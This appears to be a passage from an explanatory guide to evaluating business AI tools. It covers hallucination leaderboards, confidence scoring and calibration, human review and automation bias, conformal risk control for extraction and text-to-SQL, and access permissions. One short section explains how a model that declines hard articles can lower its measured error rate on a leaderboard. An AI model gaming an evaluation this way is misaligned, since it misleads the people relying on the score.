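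Judges may also favour text from their own model, which researchers call self-preference. FACTS Grounding uses judges from both Google and OpenAI to reduce this bias, but none from Anthropic or xAI, whose models are also ranked. In the December 2025 results, the top four models came from Google and OpenAI, which is consistent with self-preference. But OpenAI's o3 came 14th of 15, so self-preference can't explain the whole ranking.

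MMEnterprise-Bench used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, which was also one of the models tested and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna compared each response with a correct answer, which left less room for favouritism than judging from the document alone.

Scoring answers by fixed rules avoids self-preference but introduces other errors. Gupta and colleagues scored answers by matching keywords and had to change two scores after correcting a rule.

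### Why two leaderboards disagree

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported claims, runs another well-known ranking. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, and Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as faulty.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the four best models on FACTS Grounding in December 2025, scoring 69.0 and 69.6 percent. In Vectara's ranking of November 2025, the detector flagged 13.6 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries, which kept it out of the top 25, and more than 10 percent of GPT-5's. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, led that ranking with 3.3 percent but does not appear in the FACTS results. The two rankings therefore differ partly because they cover different models, and probably also because the tests work differently.

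| | FACTS Grounding | Vectara |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a user's request about a document in detail | Summarise an article in at most a fifth of its length |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | Vectara's own detector |
| One unsupported claim | The answer fails | The summary fails if its score falls below 0.5 |
| Evasive answer or refusal | Counts as wrong if it doesn't address the request | A refusal doesn't count |

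Short summaries that stay close to the original wording help a model on Vectara's test because they contain few claims that could be wrong. On FACTS Grounding, a reply can fail for being too vague. If a user asks why revenue fell, a reply that says only that the company faced challenges counts as wrong, even though the document supports it. A detailed answer satisfies the request but contains more claims, so it is more likely to include an error.

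Refusals can also change a ranking. Suppose a model would produce faulty summaries of 10 articles out of 100. If it declines to summarise five of those 10, its error rate falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent (5 out of 95). Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarises and requires at least 95 percent for its top 25, but the model in this example would just meet that requirement.

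Small differences in rank mean little on either list. On FACTS Grounding, second to fourth place are less than one point apart, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. But GPT-5.1 scored 50.0 percent, almost 20 points below the older GPT-5, so a company that switches to a newer model may get answers that stay less close to its documents.

Scores from different years are even harder to compare. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash was the first model to lead FACTS Grounding, with 83.6 percent in December 2024. A year later, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2 percent. The requests were the same, but the judging was stricter. One of the three original judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had caught only 10 of the 68 faulty answers.

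Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* cites the limits of existing detectors and presents FaithJudge, a language model that is shown examples of errors marked by people before it judges a new answer. It covers question answering as well as summaries. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), FaithJudge found errors in 6.3 percent of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.9 percent from GPT-4.1. FACTS Grounding also places both Gemini models well ahead of GPT-4.1. In all of these tests, the model is given the right document. A model that ranks first in every test can still give the wrong hotel limit if the company's search retrieves last year's policy.

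## Confidence scores and human review

Staff can't check every extracted value, query and answer, so many systems give each output a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and send only the low-scoring ones to a person. Suppose the wholesaler sets its threshold at 0.90. The total on the Harbour Timber invoice scores 0.97 and goes straight into the accounting system. The invoice number, misread as HT-1077, scores 0.62 and goes to a clerk.

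Researchers use "coverage" for the share of outputs that pass without a check and "selective risk" for the error rate among those outputs. If 700 of 1,000 fields pass and 14 of the 700 are wrong, coverage is 70 percent and selective risk is 2 percent.

An invoice skips the clerk's review only if all its important fields pass, so, as with accuracy, coverage can be much lower for invoices than for fields. If an invoice has five such fields and each passes half the time, independently of the others, about 3 percent of invoices skip review (0.5⁵).

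### Calibration and ranking

A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the outputs are right, so about nine in ten fields scored 0.9 should be correct. A score ranks well if wrong fields score lower than correct ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

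A score can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated, as in this example with 100 fields.

| Score | Fields | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |

Every wrong field scores lower than every correct one, so the AUC is 1. But all of the fields scored 0.6 are correct, instead of 60 percent of them, and none of the fields scored 0.5 are. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighted by the number of fields:

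ECE = 0.8 × |1 − 0.6| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.5| = 0.42

With a threshold of 0.90, the wholesaler would send all 100 fields to a clerk. Real tools also give scores that are too low. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) reports an average score of 0.781 from an extraction tool whose precision and recall were close to 1.

A well-calibrated score that doesn't separate correct fields from wrong ones is less useful for review than a poorly calibrated score that does. If 80 of 100 fields were correct and the system gave every field a score of 0.8, calibration would be perfect, but the clerk couldn't use the scores to find the 20 errors.

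Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix. Software replaces each score with the share of similarly scored fields that were correct in a set with known answers. This recalibration barely changes the order of the fields, so it can't fix poor ranking.

A system can have a good AUC and ECE and still be useless. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) describes Quantiphi software that scores each value and its source location separately, because either can be wrong without the other. On one set of forms, an early version found the right location for only 1.9 percent of fields. Its location score had an AUC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006, mostly because it correctly gave nearly every field a low score, but the system accepted only about 1 percent of the fields. Buyers should therefore also ask for coverage and selective risk.

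### What each signal can miss

| Signal | What raises the score | Errors it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model gave a high probability to the text it wrote | A value copied confidently from misread text |
| Stated confidence | The model reports a high number when asked | A mistake the model doesn't recognise |
| Repeated samples | The model returns the same value each time | An error it repeats every time |
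| Character recognition | OCR finds the same value, clearly printed | A value read correctly from the wrong label |
| Two different readings | A search for each field and a scan of the whole page give the same value | A mistake both readings share |

Agreement across repeated samples is an especially misleading sign of confidence, because sampling reveals only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model always reads 03/11/2026 as 11 March when the document means 3 November, all five samples agree and the wrong date gets the highest possible score.

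*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on three document collections and found that many extraction errors stay the same across repeated samples. Agreement among five samples had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.73, and in four of the six comparisons it ranked fields less well than the model's stated confidence did.

### ExtractConf

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, June 2026) presents ExtractConf, which combines three of these signals: token probabilities, character recognition and two different readings. Kumar works for the software company Perfios.

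ExtractConf sends GPT-4o, an older model, two requests for each document. The first asks for the value of each field, which can lead the model to invent values for blank ones. The second asks for a list of what is on the page, which makes the model more likely to overlook inconspicuous values. If only the first request returns a purchase order number, the number is suspect. A small classifier, trained on 1,072 fields with known answers, combines this comparison with token probabilities, OCR results, image sharpness and the value's position.

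Kumar tested the scores on 267 fields from DocILE, a collection of real business invoices. GPT-4o had got 26.6 percent of the fields wrong.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 |
| Classifier, token probabilities only | 0.880 |
| Classifier, character recognition only | 0.896 |
| Classifier, everything except the second reading | 0.911 |
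| Classifier, all signals | 0.928 |

Much of the gain seems to come from training a classifier on labelled fields, which raises the AUC for token probabilities alone from 0.705 to 0.880. The second reading adds only 0.017. That could be chance, because the test had about 71 wrong fields, which gives the AUC a margin of error of roughly 0.03 either way.

The full score ranked well but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.199. Recalibration reduced this to 0.034 and left the AUC almost unchanged.

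In the top confidence band, 99.1 percent of the values were correct. Kumar also writes that this was the accuracy at 80 percent coverage, which is impossible. Only 73.4 percent of all the fields were correct, so even a perfect confidence score would give at most 92 percent accuracy at that coverage (73.4/80). With 267 test fields, 99.1 percent is possible only if the band held 106 to 117 fields, about two fifths of the test set, and one value was wrong. With one error in so few fields, the true error rate could be as high as about 5 percent.

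Without retraining, the classifier had an AUC of 0.858 on 828 fields from shop receipts. Its calibration was poor there too, until Kumar recalibrated it on labelled receipts.

### Straight-through processing at a bank

Straight-through processing means entering extracted values into a business system without human review. Jin and colleagues, who work for the Singapore bank OCBC, published a study of it in September 2026. They used Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are newer than the models Kumar used.

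The combined score takes page layout into account. Software finds earlier documents with a similar layout and checks whether the value is where that field usually appears. In one case, Gemini returned the print date in a page's footer as the issue date, with a stated confidence of 0.995. The date was legible, so a readability check would not have caught the error. The combined score was 0.083 because issue dates rarely appear in footers.

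The table shows how many DocILE fields could be accepted using each score while keeping the error rate among accepted fields below a limit. Ranges cover the results for the two models.

| Score | At most 5% wrong | At most 10% wrong | At most 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five samples | 0.0–0.1% | 0.0–0.2% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–1.6% | 0.6–12.2% |
| Combined score, one model | 20.7–21.4% | 39.3–42.6% | 58.0–61.1% |
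| Combined score, both models | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |

The models' own signals were almost useless for this purpose, because wrong values often received very high scores too. The combined score had an AUC of about 0.91 on DocILE, close to ExtractConf's. This result is based on roughly 5,100 fields, so it is stronger evidence than ExtractConf's that combining signals works.

Coverage was limited partly because the extraction was poor. Only 52 percent of Qwen's values on these invoices were correct, so even with a perfect confidence score, no more than 57 percent of them could have been accepted at a 10 percent error rate. Even one wrong value in 20 would probably be too many for supplier payments.

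*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) reports better results from simpler signals. In six financial document workflows, having the tool cite its sources and state its confidence reduced the share of output that needed review from 100 to 49 percent. The 100 percent is an assumption, since reviewers can't choose what to skip without scores. Errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

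All of these scores can fail on unfamiliar documents. In tests by Harikrishnan and colleagues, a threshold of 0.90 accepted 45 percent of the values from familiar kinds of documents, and 94.5 percent of those were correct. On shareholder notices, which the system had not been trained on, the same threshold accepted 34 percent of the values, and only 81.9 percent of those were correct, compared with 77.2 percent if every value had been accepted. About 120 labelled fields from the new forms were enough to raise the AUC of the location score from 0.641 to 0.905. ExtractConf may have worked better on receipts because they resemble invoices.

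### How many errors reviewers catch

Sending a wrong value to a clerk helps only if the clerk notices the mistake. Some research simply assumes how often reviewers catch errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) counts every reviewed error as caught. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payments in a US food assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors they receive.

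In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 values that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. About 30 percent of the values were wrong but plausible. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the value, and a third saw an AI-written explanation. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

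| Shown to the reviewer | Time per value | Wrong values caught | Correct values rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% |

Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, between 81 and 86 percent, but people who read the AI explanation accepted nearly every value, so they did well on the correct ones and missed more than half of the wrong ones. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking is called automation bias.

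Explanations probably do less harm than the experiment suggests. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each value, but told participants that a different AI would check the values. A checker with neutral instructions might mislead people less. The explanations also made no clear difference to accuracy on short facts, such as where a study took place, and most invoice fields are short facts.

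In other ways, the catch rates may be higher than an office would achieve. The researchers excluded responses from people who had not opened the supporting information, but a busy clerk may not open it. Errors were also common enough to keep participants alert.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar effect. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence were less accurate than people who had no help. The drop was not statistically significant for people who saw the verdict alone or other help without the verdict. A review screen should therefore show the clerk the relevant part of the invoice without any argument that the value is right.

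How reviewers respond to low confidence also depends on their experience. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes a study of 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI accounting software. Senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff more often accepted its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. The article doesn't report how often either group caught errors.

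### Reviewing SQL and cited answers

There is less evidence on machine-written SQL. In the New York University study, participants could read and edit each query before running it. They worked 31 percent faster than people who wrote their own SQL. They also made more mistakes, though that difference could be due to chance. The software did not save the model's original queries, so Ipeirotis and Zheng could not calculate how many of the model's mistakes the participants caught. Participants' positive remarks during a task did not reliably predict a correct answer.

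Ipeirotis and Zheng also summarise earlier studies of tools that help people check queries. One tool, SQLucid, explains a query in plain language and highlights the matching parts. Thirty participants completed 85 percent of their tasks correctly with it, compared with 56 and 67 percent with two older tools. Another study found no significant benefit from such tools over editing the SQL directly. These results show how often people end up with a correct query, not how often they notice a wrong one.

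A manager who can't read SQL needs another kind of explanation. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested one on claims about website visits. Readers could hover over a figure to see the steps behind it, such as which visitors the system had counted. In an experiment with 90 people, some claims were deliberately wrong, and participants rated these as less accurate when they could see the steps than when they saw program code or no explanation. In a second experiment with 90 people, every claim was correct, and participants gave higher ratings when they could see the steps than when they saw no explanation.

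Law and colleagues measured ratings, so their results don't show how often people catch errors. Still, a note such as "joined orders to items, then added up order values" might lead the wholesaler's manager to question the total of 250.

The main obstacle to human review of cited answers is that many people never check the citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), only 83 of the 197 participants who received citations checked any.

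### When a check is worth its cost

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a rule for deciding whether to review a field. Let *q* be the chance that the value is right, *L* the cost of an error, *c* the cost of a check and *r* the chance that the value is still wrong afterwards. Review pays if:

c + r × L < (1 − q) × L

Suppose an error costs the wholesaler 50 euros, a check costs 1 euro and a value has a 4 percent chance of being wrong. Accepting the value unchecked costs 2.00 euros on average (0.04 × 50). If clerks catch 81 percent of errors, *r* is 0.76 percent and review costs 1.38 euros. If they catch only 40 percent, *r* is 2.4 percent and review costs 2.20 euros, more than accepting the value. Whether review is worth doing can therefore depend on the quality of the review screen.

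The example assumes that clerks never change a correct value, although they sometimes will. Lonkar recommends recording four outcomes: errors corrected, errors accepted, correct values changed, and unclear cases passed to someone else.

### Checking one model with another

Some companies use a second model to check the first model's output. According to *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026), UK business leaders do this even though they know AI makes mistakes. In the survey it describes, 56 percent said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

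Suppose two models each get 10 percent of fields wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1 percent of fields. If the second model fails on half of the fields the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 5 percent. Comparing their answers misses these errors whenever the two wrong answers match.

Two models often make the same error when the cause lies outside them. Both may receive the same misread OCR text or outdated travel policy, or both may lack the wholesaler's rule that a sale counts in the month of delivery. Choosing a second model from a different company doesn't solve these problems. Using the same model twice adds another, since a model may rate its own output too highly.

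A second model can still help with extraction. In the OCBC study, adding one raised coverage on DocILE from about 21 to 28 percent at an error rate of at most 5 percent. When the models disagreed, the software kept the value with the higher combined score, so people had to review fewer disagreements.

The checker also has to look at the source. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs that each gave nine figures from company accounts. The table shows how the number of faulty briefs it caught, out of 25, varied with how often it consulted the original filings.

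| Look-ups | Faulty briefs caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

A model that checks citations can fail even when it has access to the source. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examined claims that a model had made from memory and then given a citation. The researchers had changed the passages so that they no longer contained the remembered value. A small language model that judged whether the cited passage supported each claim did little better than chance (AUC 0.532). A simple text search for the value would have worked much better here, because the cited passage contained it for none of the 35 claims from memory, compared with 96.5 percent of the claims that came from the passages.

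Other checkers do far better. *AtomCite* (2026), which compares claims with an image of the cited page, detected 97.3 to 98.6 percent of the citation errors that two human annotators had confirmed. The only errors it missed were claims that the page partly supported.

Two checkers can also disagree widely. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two of them to 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. One flagged 28.8 percent as unsupported and the other 11.0 percent. Only 8.7 percent of the claims were flagged by both, and 31.1 percent by at least one. Reviewers would have 174 claims to check if a company sent them only those flagged by both, and 622 if it sent every flagged claim. It is unknown how many claims were actually unsupported, and therefore how many errors the shorter list would miss.

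## What a guaranteed error rate guarantees

The wholesaler's threshold of 0.90 was a guess. Its manager would probably rather choose an error rate, such as 10 percent, and have software calculate the threshold. Some statistical methods for doing this come with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee is easy to misread because it usually applies to an average, and "10 percent" can mean 10 percent of all cases or 10 percent of the accepted ones.

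### Choosing a threshold from past cases

One such method is conformal risk control, from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). It needs a calibration set, a collection of cases with known correct answers. For a text-to-SQL system, it works like this:

1. The system answers every question in the calibration set and gives each answer a confidence score.
2. For each possible threshold, software counts the answers that would pass and are wrong.
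3. The software adds one to this count, as if the next question were certain to go wrong, and divides by the number of questions plus one.
4. It picks the lowest threshold at which the result is no higher than the target.

With 199 calibration questions and a target of 10 percent, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong answers, because (19 + 1) / (199 + 1) is exactly 10 percent.

The proof treats the next question as the 200th member of the set. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that each of the 200 questions was equally likely to be the new one. The chance that the new answer passes and is wrong therefore equals the average over all 200. The extra error in step 3 allows for the worst case, so this average can't exceed 10 percent.

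The guaranteed error rate is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. The company collects only one, and if that set happens to contain unusually easy questions, the threshold will be too low for as long as the company uses it.

### A share of all questions or a share of the answers

Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 50 of them and gets 10 wrong. Its marginal risk, the wrong answers as a share of all questions, is 10 percent. Its selective risk, the error rate among the answers it gave, is 20 percent. Coverage connects the two:

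marginal risk = coverage × selective risk = 0.5 × 20% = 10%

The method above limits marginal risk. Marginal risk helps estimate how many wrong numbers will circulate in the company, but a manager looking at an answer needs to know the selective risk.

Selective risk is harder to guarantee than marginal risk. A stricter threshold never lets more wrong answers through, so it can't raise marginal risk, but it can raise selective risk. If ten answers pass and one is wrong, selective risk is 10 percent. If a stricter threshold then removes five of the correct answers, one of the remaining five is wrong, and selective risk rises to 20 percent.

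Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that their method can miss its target by a wide margin when a stricter threshold can make the error measure worse. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee for such cases, which adds an allowance to the target. The allowance depends on how much adding or removing one calibration case changes the threshold. It should be small if the confidence scores rank errors reasonably well.

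### How much a system has to leave to people

Even with a perfect confidence score, a weak system can't answer every question at a low error rate. Suppose a system gets 26 of 100 questions wrong and the target for selective risk is 10 percent. With a perfect score, the system could give all 74 correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones, the most the target allows.

Let *m* be the error rate without abstention, *a* the target and *c* the coverage. The correct answers make up at most 1 − m of all questions, and the wrong ones that pass may make up at most a × c, so:

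c ≤ (1 − m) + a × c

Solving for *c* gives a coverage of at most (1 − m) / (1 − a). The rest is the least the system must abstain on:

abstention ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a) = (0.26 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 17.8%

The system can therefore answer about 82 questions, 74 correctly and 8 wrongly. To keep the marginal risk at 10 percent, it would have to withhold only 16 of the 26 wrong answers. It could then answer 84 questions with 10 errors, a selective risk of almost 12 percent.

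Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that there is a minimum share of questions on which any method must abstain to meet a target error rate. A company can therefore check whether a target is realistic before it tunes anything. Kotte tested six open models, now out of date. On one set of general knowledge questions, they got 80 percent wrong on average, so meeting a 10 percent target would have required abstaining on at least 78 percent of the questions. On a JSON extraction task, they got about 3 percent wrong and could meet the same target without abstaining.

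Real scores rank errors imperfectly, so actual abstention is usually higher than the minimum.

### The add-one rule

Developers often choose a threshold for selective risk with a simple rule, which also adds one imaginary error but counts only the accepted cases:

(1 + wrong accepted fields) / (1 + accepted fields) ≤ target

Suppose 39 fields in the wholesaler's calibration set score above 0.90 and three of them are wrong. The rule gives 4/40, or exactly 10 percent, so the threshold passes. With four errors it gives 5/40, or 12.5 percent, and the threshold fails. Stricter targets need much more data. For a target of 1 percent, at least 99 fields must score above the threshold, even if none of them are wrong.

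The rule picks the lowest threshold that passes, even if some higher ones fail, as in this example:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 39 | 3 | 10.0%, passes |
| 0.85 | 49 | 5 | 12.0%, fails |
| 0.80 | 59 | 5 | 10.0%, passes |

The software would choose 0.80. That may be the right choice, but when many thresholds are tried, one can pass by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a slightly stricter rule than this one, with 25 calibration cases and a target of 20 percent, has an expected error rate of 20.8 percent. The excess is small, but it shows that a rule of this kind doesn't always meet its target, even in the ideal case where past and future cases come from exactly the same source.

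The researchers also propose a repair, which starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and lowers it only a little. The repair can be very cautious. On one multiple-choice test with a 20 percent error target, a model got about 16 percent of the questions wrong, so it could have answered all of them and still met the target. The repaired method accepted only 77.5 percent of its answers, and 7.8 percent of those were wrong.

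### Three problems with real receipts

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tested the add-one rule on real model output in August 2026. Gurram, who works for the company Zasti AI, released a free extraction-checking tool, VerifyDoc, with the study. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the text of 800 shop receipts and got 49.0 percent right. Gurram then randomly split the receipts in half, chose a threshold on one half, measured the errors on the other, and repeated this 40 times. Each repetition simulates a company that calibrates on 400 receipts and then processes 400 more.

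Three problems appeared, which Gurram measured mostly on a smaller set of 6,901 fields:

- **Errors cluster within documents.** If a receipt has a confusing layout, several of its fields are likely to be wrong together. A thousand fields therefore provided only about as much information as 465 independent ones. With a target of 10 percent, the add-one rule gave an average selective risk of 10.5 percent.
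- **The score and the threshold came from the same data.** Gurram trained a program to combine several confidence signals into one score. When the program learned from the same fields that later set the threshold, it looked better on them than it really was. It accepted 41.6 percent of the fields, but 12.7 percent of those were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the target in 95 percent of the repetitions. Using separate receipts for the two steps reduced coverage to 26.6 percent and the error rate to 9.2 percent.
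- **Many fields had the same score.** In one run, the software skipped a check that compares each value with its source text, which left only 257 different scores. A threshold has to accept all the fields with the same score or none of them. The smallest group it could accept had 245 fields, and 11.4 percent of them were wrong, so no threshold met the target.

The first two problems let too many errors through. The third makes the system reject nearly everything, which at least is easy to notice.

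### The price of a stronger promise

A company that wants more than a good average can ask for confidence in its own threshold by checking how often a system with a true error rate of 10 percent would match the observed result by luck. Such a system would make three or fewer errors in 39 independent fields 44 percent of the time, so three errors are weak evidence that the true rate is below 10 percent. It would make at most one error only 9 percent of the time. At 90 percent confidence, a single threshold chosen in advance could therefore have at most one error among its 39 fields, while the add-one rule allows three.

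Gurram compared several levels of guarantee on all 13,859 fields, with a target of 10 percent.

| Guarantee | Coverage | Selective risk | Repetitions over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average, trained score | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| On average, simpler score | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, adjusted for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
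| 90% confidence, if documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first row meets its 10 percent error target on average, but almost half of the simulated companies would have had a higher error rate. Its coverage is better than it looks because 51 percent of the fields were wrong, so even with a perfect score, only about 54 percent of all fields could have been accepted at this target.

The drop from 31.8 to 17.1 percent results from two changes, because only the first row uses the trained score. The guarantee of 90 percent confidence lowered coverage by about four percentage points relative to the second row.

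Only the assumption in the last row suits documents. It requires receipts to be independent of each other but allows errors in fields on the same receipt to be correlated. At this receipt level, the method accepted no fields in 19 of the 40 repetitions. The 2.0 percent error rate counts those repetitions as zero; in the other 21, the error rate was 3.8 percent. The guarantee applies to the average error rate per receipt, so a receipt with two accepted fields counts as much as one with twenty. When Gurram kept the data for the score and the threshold fully separate at this level too, coverage fell to 0.6 percent, which would leave a clerk's workload practically unchanged.

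Results also depend on the model. The guarantee on the average error rate held with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-14B, which accepted 16.7 and 14.9 percent of the fields, respectively. The methods that guarantee an error rate with 90 percent confidence accepted at most 0.5 percent of the fields.

All these error rates come from an automatic comparison with an answer key, which sometimes led to correct values being counted as errors. Three people independently checked 149 accepted fields and found only two errors, or 1.3 percent. Gurram attributes the difference to the answer key, because 21 percent of the flagged errors were correct values. Correcting for that would lower an error rate of about 10 percent only to about 8 percent, so either the key must have been wrong more often among the accepted fields, or the sample happened to contain unusually few errors. In either case, the faulty key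 made the threshold stricter than necessary.

### When the calibration answers are too lenient

Faulty labels can also have the opposite effect. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, September 2026) studied this problem in text-to-SQL by testing four open models specialised in SQL on Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 reworded questions from the Spider benchmark.

For each question, a model wrote 50 queries. Software ran them and grouped those that returned the same result. The system answered with a query from the largest group and used that group's share of the queries as its confidence score. If 40 of the 50 queries returned the same result, the score was 0.80. Conformal risk control then set a threshold for a marginal risk of 10 percent. Half of the questions were used for calibration and the other half for testing.

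Calibration requires labeling answers as correct or incorrect, usually by checking whether they match the reference result on the benchmark's own database. By that standard, all four models stayed within the guaranteed error rate, with marginal risks between 9.5 and 10.0 percent. When Liu and colleagues judged the same answers with Spider's test suite of dozens of databases, the risk rose to between 13 and 20 percent.

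The test suite still relies on the reference queries, so the researchers also asked two SQL experts to judge 1,028 answers from two of the models. The experts had to run each query and didn't see the reference queries or the automatic verdicts. They agreed on whether an answer was right in 97.9 percent of cases.

| Model | One database | Test suite | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
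| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

Judged by the experts, the error rate was 20.0 percent for one model and 17.2 percent for the other, compared with the guaranteed 10 percent. These are shares of all questions, so the error rate among the answers a user would see was slightly higher. Where the experts found a question too vague to judge, the researchers used the test suite's result. Handling those questions in other ways changed the figures, but they always stayed well above 10 percent.

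The test suite catches many wrong queries that match the reference on a single database by chance, but it still accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. Among the answers it accepted, the experts judged 17.7 percent of XiYan-32B's and 15.1 percent of Kwai-32B's to be wrong. Among those it rejected, they judged only 36.8 percent of XiYan-32B's and 36.3 percent of Kwai-32B's to be wrong.

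The test suite can count too few or too many errors, depending on how many answers it rejects. Before any abstention, it rejected about 14 of every 100 answers from XiYan-32B. By the experts' percentages, about 9 of those 14 were not wrong, but about 15 of the 86 accepted answers were, so the model made roughly 20 errors rather than 14. For Kwai-32B, the suite rejected about 26 of every 100 answers. About 17 of those were not wrong, and about 11 of the accepted answers were, which gives roughly 20 errors rather than 26.

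Many of the unfair rejections come from faulty reference queries. The researchers estimate that these affect 17.5 percent of the questions. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" in lower case and finds nobody, so a model that returns the right number counts as wrong.

Calibrating on the test suite instead of the single database lowered the expert-judged risk by only 1.4 to 4.6 points. The reduction came almost entirely from declining more questions, since the answers were nearly always the same. A company that wants a meaningful guarantee for its own database therefore needs people to check the calibration answers first.

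### New suppliers, changed tables and different users

Even with perfect labels, the guarantee applies only while new cases resemble the calibration set. A new supplier's invoices may put the order number where earlier invoices had the invoice number, and the model may be just as confident as before. A database team may add a second sales table, or a company may switch to a newer model whose scores mean something different. In each case, the old threshold stays in use even though the calculation behind it no longer applies.

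Kotte tested thresholds chosen on one collection of texts or questions by using them on another. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10 percent target in 14 of 16 tests. The models got at least 40 percent wrong on the new material, so they could have met the target only by abstaining often.

Liu and colleagues tested a milder change by setting the threshold on nine databases and using it on ten others. The marginal risk, judged by the benchmark's own databases, was between 8.9 and 11.0 percent, which is close to the target. But those databases are small, and a company's new tables may differ more from its old ones.

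A guaranteed error rate can stop holding when the mix of users changes, even if the system stays the same. Suppose the sales staff ask 80 percent of the questions and get wrong answers 5 percent of the time, while the finance staff ask the rest and get wrong answers 30 percent of the time. The overall error rate is 10 percent. If finance starts asking half of the questions, it rises to 17.5 percent. Even before that change, the 10 percent average concealed the finance staff's higher error rate.

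A separate threshold for each group would address this, but each group would need enough calibration cases of its own. Gurram found that dividing the fields in a collection of scanned forms into three groups reduced coverage at 90 percent confidence from 28.0 to 14.9 percent.

Software can also adjust the threshold as results come in. In Kotte's tests, this reduced the number of settings that missed the target from 15 of 25 to one when the change was gradual. It didn't help with a sudden move to different material, where 14 of 16 tests still failed.

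The difficulty arises partly because this method learns only from the answers it accepts. Kotte proves that, if there are no limits on how the data can change, no method with such limited feedback can both accept answers and guarantee their error rate. A method that also learned the correct result for rejected cases met the target in all 16 tests by abstaining whenever it lacked evidence.

The wholesaler has the reverse problem. Its clerk corrects the fields that fail the threshold, so the company learns which of those were wrong but not whether the accepted fields are right. Someone also has to check a random sample of the accepted fields to find out whether the guarantee still holds.

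## Access rights, hostile text and unsafe queries

An error rate counts a correct answer as a success regardless of who receives it or how the system produced it. If a warehouse worker at the wholesaler asks the copilot what the finance director earns and gets the right figure, an accuracy test won't detect a problem. It also won't detect that the query behind a correct sales total slowed the database so much that nobody could enter orders for ten minutes.

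### How permissions reach the data

After an employee signs in to the copilot, the copilot sends a request to a file store or database, which returns the data that the request's permissions allow. The file store or database can apply the employee's own access rights only if the request identifies the employee.

*Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes three main types of permission for outside applications in Microsoft 365. A delegated permission lets the application act for the signed-in user and reach only what that user may open. A resource-specific permission limits the application to particular parts of Microsoft Teams, such as one team or chat. An application permission gives it its own access to data across the whole organisation, whoever is using it.

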